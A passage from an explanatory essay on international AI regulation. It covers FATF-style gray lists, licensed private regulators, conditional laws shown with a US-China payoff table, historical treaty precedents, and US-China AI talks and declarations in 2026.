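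The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, works in a similar way. It publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of dealing with them, which gives governments a strong reason to pass laws against money laundering. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) found that a gray listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

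The method works best on countries that need the members more than the members need them. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it over the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. An AI scheme could probably stop a company from escaping to a small country with lax rules. To put the same pressure on China, members would have to give up Chinese goods whose makers used Chinese AI, which may soon be most Chinese goods. Customs officers also can't tell by inspecting a washing machine whether an AI system helped design it. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so it might not qualify for a certificate itself.

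### Private regulators that several countries recognize

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested another way to regulate AI companies across borders without a world regulator in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would decide what results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. If several governments licensed the same regulator, a company could satisfy all of those governments by hiring it, and countries with few AI experts could rely on experts from elsewhere.

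This would reach any company that wanted to sell in a participating country. A private regulator with offices in San Francisco and Beijing might also be able to work in both more easily than an American official could. But China would have to let it in, and a regulator that knew both countries' secrets would be a valuable target for spies.

Mutual recognition is only as strict as the laxest government whose licenses count. European officials used to rely heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American airliners. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the Europeans insisted on examining the redesigned plane themselves, and they cleared it about two months after the Americans did. A government can always stop relying on another's approval in this way, but with AI it might learn too late that it should have.

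### Laws that wait for each other

A government that fears slowing down alone could pass a limit on the pace of AI development that takes effect only when its rival adopts a similar one. If the United States and China were the rivals, neither country's law would take effect until both had passed one, and both countries would keep racing until then.

| | China passes the law | China doesn't |
|---|---|---|
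| **US passes the law** | US gets 3, China gets 3 | US gets 1, China gets 1 |
| **US doesn't** | US gets 1, China gets 1 | US gets 1, China gets 1 |

If China passes its law, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by passing one too and 1 by refusing. If China doesn't, the United States gets 1 either way. Passing the law therefore can't leave the United States worse off, even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it can no longer end up as the only country that slows down. Katzke and Futerman suggest conditional commitments of this kind for trust dilemmas.

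In 1815, Congress offered to drop extra duties on any country's ships as soon as that country dropped its own extra duties on American ones, and Britain agreed within months. The Montreal Protocol on ozone would likewise take effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, and it did so less than 16 months after the first countries signed.

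Other conditions have gone unmet. The European Union once offered to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never judged that they had. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. Even with the Basel accord, the EU postponed some of its rules under the latest version when the United States put off its own final rules, so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage. A conditional law on AI should therefore name as few countries as possible, perhaps only China and the United States.

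The table also leaves out cheating. If China passed a law and didn't enforce it, the American law would take effect and the United States would get 0. Somebody would have to judge whether China was really slowing down, which brings back the problem of inspections. A conditional law would also do nothing about the race among American companies until both laws were in force.

### What governments have agreed so far

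Trump and Xi's governments discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They made more progress in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. After the two presidents met in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

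Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The governments may not even have agreed on what to call the technology. The White House said both would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement does not affect how fast companies develop AI,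 and Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead.

Regular meetings strengthen the expectation of future dealings, which Axelrod and Keohane considered important to cooperation. Shenzhen was the presidents' third meeting of 2026, and they planned a fourth in December. But their relationship depends on them personally rather than on institutions, and an AI agreement would have to outlast both men's time in office. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

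Wider declarations have attracted more countries, but not the United States or China, the two that matter most. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he cannot compel them to do so.

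More ambitious plans face the problem of which side must act first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for an international AI monopoly to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under the control of an international authority. The United States wanted the controls in place before it gave up its bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and neither would give way. The paper suggests starting with something much smaller, such as inviting Chinese experts to existing forums on AI safety.

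Domestic rules can come before an international agreement, as they did in banking. Congress required American banks to hold more capital in 1983, five years before the Basel accord, which gave American officials a rule to offer and the power to enforce it. Some people think domestic rules should wait for diplomacy, a view stated in the title of Nur Laiq's article *Want AI Regulation? Sign a US-China AI Deal First*. But an American president who promised China today that OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down would have no clear legal power to make them do it, and China's government would have good reason to ask for a law granting that power before it signed anything.
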